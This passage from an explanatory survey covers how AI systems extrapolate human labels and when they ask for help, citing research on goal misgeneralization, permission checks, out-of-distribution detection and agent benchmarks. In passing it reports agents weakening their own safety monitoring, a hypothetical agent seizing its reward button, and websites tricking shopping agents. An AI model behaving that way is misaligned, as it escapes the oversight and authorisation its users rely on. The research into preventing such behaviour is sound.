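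One reply is that neural networks favour simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". An objection is that this helps only when the unwanted rule is more complicated. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits, and an agent that follows it has a reason to take control of the button. For the canisters, too, colour is probably easier to learn than danger.

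Under another proposal, the AI trusts each label according to how familiar the situation is. In situations that people understand fully and quickly, it treats their labels as correct. In less familiar ones, it studies cases where people changed their minds after careful thought. It uses these corrections to predict which labels are wrong in situations so unfamiliar that even careful thought wouldn't reveal the mistake.

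This stops the AI from treating every human label as the truth. But the corrections only show where a person's considered opinion differs from her first impression, so the rule "whatever a careful human would conclude" still fits all the data, and it fails in the unfamiliar situations the proposal is meant to handle. Critics also point out that it's unclear what a correct judgment means where people could never give reliable feedback.

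### Does permission cover the consequences?

Permissions are ambiguous in the same way. If a user asks a software agent to buy a laptop, she has presumably authorised it to click the checkout button. But if the shop has added a warranty to the basket, the same click also buys something she never asked for. Other side effects can be more serious. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

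Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, attach permission to consequences instead of actions. Their system, Veer, infers what the user authorised from her original request. Web pages can help it identify which laptop she meant, but they can't add permissions. Before each action, Veer predicts the consequences and classifies them as authorised, unauthorised or uncertain. If the classification is uncertain, Veer looks for more evidence and blocks the action if doubt remains. If the consequences are unauthorised, it tries to change the cause, for example by removing the warranty, and then lets the agent continue.

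The researchers tested Veer on 88 tasks in which a website tried to trick the agent. Without any defence, the agent completed 60.2% of the tasks without falling for the trick. With Veer, it completed 85.2%. When Veer only blocked unauthorised actions, the agent completed 50.0%, fewer than with no defence, although the tricks succeeded less often. For example, blocking the checkout avoids the warranty but also prevents the purchase the user wanted.

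On tasks that combined several tricks, at least one trick still succeeded 14.7% of the time with Veer, compared with 54.4% without it. Veer also depends on a language model to interpret the request, and the request may fit more than one rule. For example, "Order my usual groceries" might or might not allow substitutes.

### Labels that separate rival rules

The most direct remedy is to label states where the rival rules disagree. For the canisters, two labels are enough, one for red with water and one for blue with acid. In the experiment with 20 policies, one question from each of the six tags would have exposed the refusals.

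Small changes to the training data can greatly affect which rule an agent learns. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learn to run right and mostly ignore the coin when it is elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. However, an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on the location until the cheese appeared across a fairly large area. The number of examples needed to separate the rules therefore depends on the task and on how strongly the agent favours the wrong rule.

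A developer also has to compare an agent's success rate with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with coins on the right still got the coin in 59% of levels with randomly placed coins. The baseline was 55.5%, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident, so the 59% is only weak evidence that the agent partly understood the goal.

Separating labels require someone to think of the rival rule and know the right answer. In the vault, the obstacle is knowing the right answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer to both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. But unless somebody knows in which situation the diamond was stolen, a reporter could also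 earn this reward by responding to some irrelevant difference. Lang and colleagues mention the more practical option of combining easy judgments of appearances with a few that take more effort and are based on full information. For example, an engineer could inspect the installed software in 1% of cases, as long as an inspection can reveal the fault.

### Stated reasons

A supervisor can rule out many rules at once by explaining her veto. Saying "Don't lift that, it contains acid" excludes the colour rule without her having to judge a blue canister of acid. One reply to the vase example compares the AI to a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase. The child doesn't conclude that he may break other things. But he already knows why people dislike breakages, and an AI would need similar knowledge to interpret the supervisor's reason correctly.

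The reasons people give can also be incomplete or based on appearances. If the person reading the log says she approves "because there were no errors", her reason fits both an installation that worked and one whose failure was hidden. A reason based on consequences, such as "because the program runs", would distinguish the two, but only if she had checked that the program runs.

### Keeping several models in disagreement

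If nobody can determine which rule is right, the system can keep more than one. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses how to extend a concept sensibly to changed situations, and whether there is only one way to do so. Elsewhere, Armstrong imagines showing an AI videos of happy people to explain what we want. The AI might conclude that we want happy people or that we want more such videos, and the second conclusion fits the evidence better. He argues that the AI would be safer pursuing both goals than pursuing only the videos.

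A cautious way to handle vetoes is to block an action if any of the models would veto it. If one model follows the colour rule and another follows the danger rule, the robot lifts neither red canisters nor acid. But it also leaves behind red canisters of water, which are safe, and each model the developer adds can block more safe actions.

Getting a model that follows the right rule is difficult. Training several copies may not produce one, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they repeated training from different random starting points. A developer could instead train the models to match every human label while disagreeing as much as possible on unjudged states. Unlabelled recordings can't show which rule is right, but they would help here, because a recording of a blue canister of acid gives the models something to disagree about. But the models might disagree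 about irrelevant details, such as the position of a sticker, and block harmless actions. In the vault, they might also simulate different humans who would all mistake the same fake diamond for the real one.

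## When should the system ask instead of extrapolating?

A warehouse robot that can't tell whether its supervisor objects to red canisters or to acid can ask her before it lifts the next one. Asking about every canister would be safe, but she might as well move them herself. With risk defined as before, the robot should ask whenever

(chance that the extrapolated label is wrong) × (cost of acting on it if it is) > cost of asking

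If a question costs $1, as assumed earlier, a car that risks a $5 missed exit should ask only when it is more than 20% likely to be wrong. A car that risks a $5 million collision should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds one in five million.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a rule of this kind for a language model that can hand its task to a stronger one. The weaker model keeps updating its estimate of its own chance of success and hands the task over when the expected benefit is large enough. The paper proves a limit on the resulting losses, but the limit depends on how accurate those estimates are. No agent can estimate a chance of one in five million from experience if the situation is new to it. Another approach uses distance instead of probability, and the agent asks when it is too far from any state that a human has judged.

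### Local generalization

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can either act or ask a supervisor, who then shows what she would do. Let μ(s, a) be the chance that action a in state s avoids catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and let π_h(s) be the supervisor's action in state s. The agent never observes μ. Local generalization is the assumption that, for all states s and s′,

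|μ(s, π_h(s)) − μ(s, π_h(s′))| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

Both terms are the chance of avoiding catastrophe in state s, the first with the action the supervisor would choose there and the second with the action she chose in s′.

A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), compares two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot. If the spots are otherwise alike, the cancer risk is probably similar, so a doctor's decision about the first should suit the second. If L is 0.05 per millimetre, reusing her decision lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.005. But if the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm, the assumption may fail when size is recorded only as a number. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the X-rays would place these two spots far apart. The assumption would then hold, but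 only because the distance between X-rays already reflects where the doctor's decision changes.

Lipschitz continuity, which gave the robot mower its safe radius, compares the same action in two states. Local generalization compares two actions in one state. If μ is Lipschitz continuous for every action and the supervisor always picks the best action, local generalization follows with a constant of 2L:

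μ(s, π_h(s′)) ≥ μ(s′, π_h(s′)) − L · d(s, s′)
≥ μ(s′, π_h(s)) − L · d(s, s′)
≥ μ(s, π_h(s)) − 2L · d(s, s′)

The first and third steps move an action from one state to the other, and the second holds because π_h(s′) is the best action in s′.

Local generalization can also hold where Lipschitz continuity fails. When a car passes from dry road onto ice, its chance of avoiding a crash may drop sharply whatever it does. But if slowing down gently is right on both surfaces, the agent can still copy the supervisor's action from the dry road. A demonstrated action can be extrapolated to some extent here because the guarantee is relative to the supervisor. The agent does almost as well as she would have done, even if she would have been in danger too. A bare approval could not be extrapolated in the lawn example because the guarantee there was absolute.

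### Many small mistakes

Local generalization limits the harm from one mistake, but small mistakes add up. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues define an agent's regret as the supervisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run minus the agent's. They prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero as runs get longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so on some problems the supervisor would certainly avoid catastrophe and the agent would almost certainly cause it. This holds even if the agent knows L and sees all the states in advance.

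The proof divides a line of states into equal sections. In each section, one of the two possible actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the section's edges but becomes slightly dangerous towards the middle, with the danger rising as quickly as L allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, either one can be the fully safe action in any section, whatever happens in the neighbouring sections. Asking about one section therefore gives no information about the others.

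Suppose the line has length 1, L is 1, and there are 10,000 sections. The wrong action then has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most 10% of the sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong about half the time, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

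With a million sections, each mistake would lower the agent's chance of survival so little that even an agent that was wrong at every step would survive with a probability of at least 61%. The proof therefore uses far more sections than the agent has questions, but far fewer than it has steps.

### Limiting the supervisor's possible rules

The construction needs a supervisor whose rule can switch arbitrarily thousands of times. Real rules, such as "brake if the gap is below some distance", are usually simpler. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the supervisor's rule belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, an agent can bring both its regret and its rate of asking towards zero as runs get longer.

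A class is "learnable" if it has a finite VC dimension and the states are not too concentrated in any small region. It is also learnable when an opponent may choose every state, provided it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes such an opponent can force even on the best learner. Thresholds on a line, for example, have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can keep choosing states closer and closer to the threshold.

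A simple class of rules isn't enough to make extrapolation safe without local generalization. Plaut and colleagues show this with an example in which the supervisor takes one action inside a single short interval and another everywhere else, and any mistake is catastrophic. Suppose the interval is one of 10,000 sections and the agent can ask 1,000 questions. The agent has at least a 90% chance of never asking about that section, but it will enter it about 100 times in a million steps. If it takes the usual action there, it causes a catastrophe. If it guesses that some other section is the exception, it almost certainly causes a catastrophe in that one.

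The two assumptions do different work. A learnable class limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and local generalization limits what each mistake costs.

### Act if a judged state is near, otherwise ask

The algorithm in the sequel repeats four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action by a weighted vote among candidate rules from the class.
2. It looks up the states where it asked because they were unfamiliar and the supervisor chose that same action. If the nearest is within a distance ε, the agent carries out its proposal.
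3. Otherwise, it asks the supervisor, does what she does, and stores the state with her action.
4. On a small random share of all steps, it also asks her in order to update the vote. Candidate rules that disagree with her lose weight.

The system must compare the current state only with stored states where the supervisor took the proposed action. Suppose the proposed action is for a car to overtake a lorry. If the supervisor braked in the most similar stored state, that state doesn't support overtaking, however close it is. The car has to find a nearby state where she overtook. When it finds one, local generalization guarantees that overtaking is at most L · ε worse than what she would do now.

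If the agent makes M mistakes, the total cost is therefore at most M · L · ε. A smaller ε makes each mistake cheaper but requires more questions, because the number of stored states needed to cover n dimensions grows like 1/εⁿ. Plaut and colleagues balance the two by choosing, for a run of T steps,

ε = T^(−1/(n+1))

questions ≈ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

regret factor ≈ T^(−1/(2n+2))

These rates leave out constants and logarithms. For a million steps, they give:

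| Dimensions | Threshold ε | Questions | Mistakes | Regret factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The regret factor is the number of mistakes times ε. It shows how the guarantee weakens, but it isn't a probability, because L and other constants multiply it. With ten dimensions, the agent asks on more than half of its steps and the guarantee is still almost worthless. To ask on only 1% of steps, the agent would need a run of 100 million steps in one dimension and 10⁴⁴ in ten.

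The sequel extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward when some actions can't be undone. It compares the agent's whole run with a separate run by the supervisor from the same start. Many earlier analyses instead compared the agent with an ideal policy in the states the agent had reached. By that measure, an agent that drove into a ditch on the first step would do well, because the ideal policy couldn't do better from the ditch either. Plaut and colleagues prove that the reward lost is at most about T times the regret for catastrophe, if each step's reward is at most 1. Over a million steps in one dimension, the loss is about 32,000, or 3% of the maximum, again ignoring constants.

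The sequel says that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Part of the algorithm requires a lot of computation, and the agent starts with no labels, so it has to ask questions across the whole space. An initial set of labelled states could reduce the number of questions considerably. The analysis also assumes that the supervisor answers before the agent has to act, which is realistic for a surgical robot that can pause but not for a car about to hit a lorry.

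### Can an agent tell that a state is unfamiliar?

The algorithm doesn't need to know L, but it needs exact distances to the judged states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

Many detectors reuse a classifier trained on familiar data. Some flag an input if the classifier's internal features for it are far from those of the training examples, and others if the classifier is unsure about the label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither test shows whether an input is unfamiliar. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because the network was not trained to distinguish dogs from cats, their features overlapped. A detector based on those features ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random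 image from the known classes only 54% of the time. Uncertainty is no more reliable, since a classifier may be unsure about an ambiguous picture of a familiar object and confident about an object it has never seen.

Choosing better features helps only if the developer knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful features for a particular set of unfamiliar images, the detector's score rose by more than ten points on average. But the features that helped with one set made the detector worse on others. Larger models, more data and ensembles didn't remove the problem.

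Even perfect detection of new data wouldn't quite meet a supervisor's needs. A car may encounter dusk for the first time without any change in what the supervisor would do, while a child behind a parked car changes her decision even on a street where the car has driven many times.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 simulated environments including mazes, video games and robot arms. The agents had mastered their training tasks and then faced changed versions of them. No method came first in more than three environments. Handing over at random, at a rate tuned in advance, was often competitive. Simple measures of the agent's uncertainty clearly beat a detector of unfamiliar inputs in ten environments. Training the handover rule on the test tasks with the expert present gave much better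 results in ten environments, so better decisions were possible.

The success of random handovers reflects the scoring more than their safety. The score was the reward minus a penalty for using the expert, so an agent that missed a handover lost only some reward. If one mistake were fatal, an agent that asked for help on a random 30% of steps would still act alone on 70% of the dangerous ones.

### Guarantees that assume familiar conditions

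Conformal prediction seems useful when detectors are poor, because its guarantee holds even if the underlying score is bad. A developer collects steps on which a robot needed help and records its uncertainty on each. She then sets the alarm threshold so that 80% of these uncertainty scores exceed it. The robot will ask on about 80% of future steps where it needs help, but only if those steps come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

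*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested ways to decide when a robot arm in a toy kitchen should ask for help. Under familiar conditions, a conformal threshold caught 82% of the steps that needed help, in line with its guarantee, but about two-thirds of its alarms were false. A small neural network trained on step-by-step human labels caught 78%, and a fifth of its alarms were false. The network used the whole sequence of uncertainty values within each step instead of a single summary.

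The researchers then moved the objects and added new ones, so the conformal guarantee no longer applied. The threshold still caught most of the steps that needed help, but it raised so many false alarms that its accuracy was close to chance. All the methods got worse, though the networks trained on step-by-step labels declined least. The conformal method erred by asking for help too often, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will err in that direction. If a robot were confident but wrong about the new objects, the same threshold would miss its errors.

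More encouragingly, networks trained on the real kitchen also worked well on simulated tasks with a differently trained version of the robot's control model. Signs that a robot is struggling may therefore carry over to new settings better than its skills do. But these signs indicate that the robot is failing at its task, and they may be absent when it succeeds at something its supervisor would forbid.

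### Do language models ask when they should?

In 2025, *AbstentionBench* tested language models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer and found that the models, even those trained to reason step by step, struggled to abstain from answering.

Agents face a harder version of this problem, because they may discover a gap only after they have started working. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured several essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. With the facts restored, leading models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks. When they had to notice the gaps and ask a simulated human, they solved 4% to 24%. Some models rarely asked, while others asked many vague questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for asking relevant questions became better at both asking and solving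 tasks, and the improvement in one domain carried over to the other.

An agent may also lack permission even when it has all the facts. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, describes a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in her Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash is reasonable because she can restore it for 30 days, but deleting it permanently may not be. The wording of the two situations is almost identical, and an agent that stores both as the same action, "remove file", could treat her approval of the first as a nearby label for the second. The distance check prevents this only if the agent counts them as different actions.

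Pochampally tested ten models by asking them to judge a proposed action, then by giving them the task and the tools to carry it out. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it acted than when it judged, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who tests an agent by asking what it would do may therefore overestimate how often it will ask. When the experimenters stated the rules explicitly, three of the models followed them almost perfectly, so a developer who knows where a boundary lies should write it down instead of leaving the agent to infer it.

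A sensible policy for when to ask may not transfer between models. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested language models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. The models' confidence was often inaccurate, and some tended to hand decisions to a human where others tended to act. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how often a system asks, even if its instructions stay the same.

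### How long should the help last?

The inequality at the start of this section treats each decision separately, but an answer also changes what happens next. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, trained a model to estimate an agent's chance of completing a household task from its current state. The estimate worked well for deciding when to abandon a task but poorly for requesting help one step at a time. Each time a stronger model stepped in, the estimate rose above the threshold and the agent took over again, only to get back into difficulty soon afterward and ask for more help. In one example, this did worse than asking at random moments.

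Their remedy takes later requests into account. The agent asks if

cost of one request < (gain in the chance of success) / (extra requests expected in total)

Suppose asking now would raise the agent's chance of success from 50% to 80% but lead to two extra requests overall, including this one. The agent should ask only if the penalty for each request is less than 15% of the value of completing the task. With this rule, the agent did about as well with roughly one intervention per task as it did with help at every step, which took about eight interventions.

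### Asking about states before visiting them

In the approaches described so far, the agent asks once it has reached an unfamiliar state, which may be too late. A learner can instead generate possible situations and ask about those. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes an early method called ReQueST. It first trains a model of how the environment behaves, using random movements or safe demonstrations. It then generates imaginary trajectories, a user scores each step, and a reward model learns from the scores. The agent starts acting only when the user is satisfied with the reward model.

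ReQueST looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- those on which several reward models disagree most
- those with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal errors that an agent would exploit
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which are likely to include unsafe states
- those least like the trajectories it has already shown

In one test of ReQueST, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. During training the agent started near the bottom left corner, far from the trap, so agents trained on real behaviour learned to find the goal but never learned about the trap. In the final test the agent started at the top right, with the trap in its way, and those trained on real behaviour crashed in most attempts. ReQueST had already queried the user about imaginary states in and around the trap, and its agent learned to avoid crashing altogether. The users in these experiments were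 simulated, and the environments were simple.

Asking a human about a hypothetical scene replaces an extrapolated label with a human one, but she judges only what the model generates. The video models that predicted no collision just before real crashes would have shown her a safe drive, and she would have approved it. Leike and Reddy found a trade-off between realistic questions and informative ones. The most informative scene may be one that could never happen, and her answer about it would not be useful.

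Later methods stay closer to the agent's actual path. Predictive Preference Learning demands much less of its model than generating whole trajectories would, but it covers only dangers that are already close. PAINT has to enter some traps to learn about them. A developer could use a simulator to look for distant hazards and short-term predictions to check the next few moves.

### Auditing extrapolated labels

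An agent that never asks about familiar states can't discover that one of its labels is wrong. A developer can find such errors by having people check a random sample of the labels the agent relied on. As with the matches between similar states, if 300 checks find no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce that result only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. If the checks find one error, this upper limit rises to about 1.6%. If the checkers overlook half of all errors, the limit after 300 checks with no errors found is 2%, and no number of checks will reveal an error that all the checkers would make.

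The limit applies only to the distribution she sampled. In the earlier example of the parked cars, an audit done before the car learned to seek out narrow gaps could measure an error rate of only 1%, even if half of the car's later decisions relied on wrong labels.

Rare but serious actions need their own sample for the same reason. If 1% of an agent's approvals concern irreversible actions, a random sample of 300 contains about three of them. Checking a separate sample of 300 irreversible actions takes no more work than checking the random sample, and it gives a 1% limit for those actions specifically. For actions that could kill someone, even that limit is far too weak, and the agent should keep asking.

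Audits can also help set the threshold for asking. The developer can group extrapolated labels by their distance from the nearest judged state with the same action and check 300 in each group. If she finds no errors in the two nearest groups and 12 in the third, the error rate in the third is about 4%, and she could set the threshold at the outer edge of the second. This method doesn't require knowing L, but it averages the error rate over each group, so it may miss a sharp boundary inside one.

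Matched pairs are better at finding such boundaries. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule after seeing the benchmark. It agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but it changed its decision in only 9 of 48 pairs (19%) that differed in one important feature, such as whether a deletion was permanent. The models changed their decisions in 46% to 71% of the pairs. High agreement on ordinary cases therefore doesn't show that an agent notices what should change its answer. These rates don't measure whether the decisions were right, since a model can react to the feature and still choose badly.

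An audit of familiar tasks may be especially misleading about safety. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports experiments in which students learned to imitate safe and unsafe teachers at either steering a quadcopter or managing customer records with a language model. The students imitated both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but those with safe teachers generalized much less well to new tasks. The developer therefore has to sample again whenever the task changes. Retraining also requires a new sample, because it changes the states the agent visits.

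The random questions in the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues can serve as a continuous audit, because they include states the agent considers familiar and always come from its current surroundings. A car that makes ten decisions per second and has a person check a random 1% of them would collect about 300 checks in its first 50 minutes in a new city. But those checks might all come from a few streets in the same weather, and so provide little evidence about the rest of the city. Until the audit has covered other districts and conditions, the car should use a stricter threshold and ask more often.
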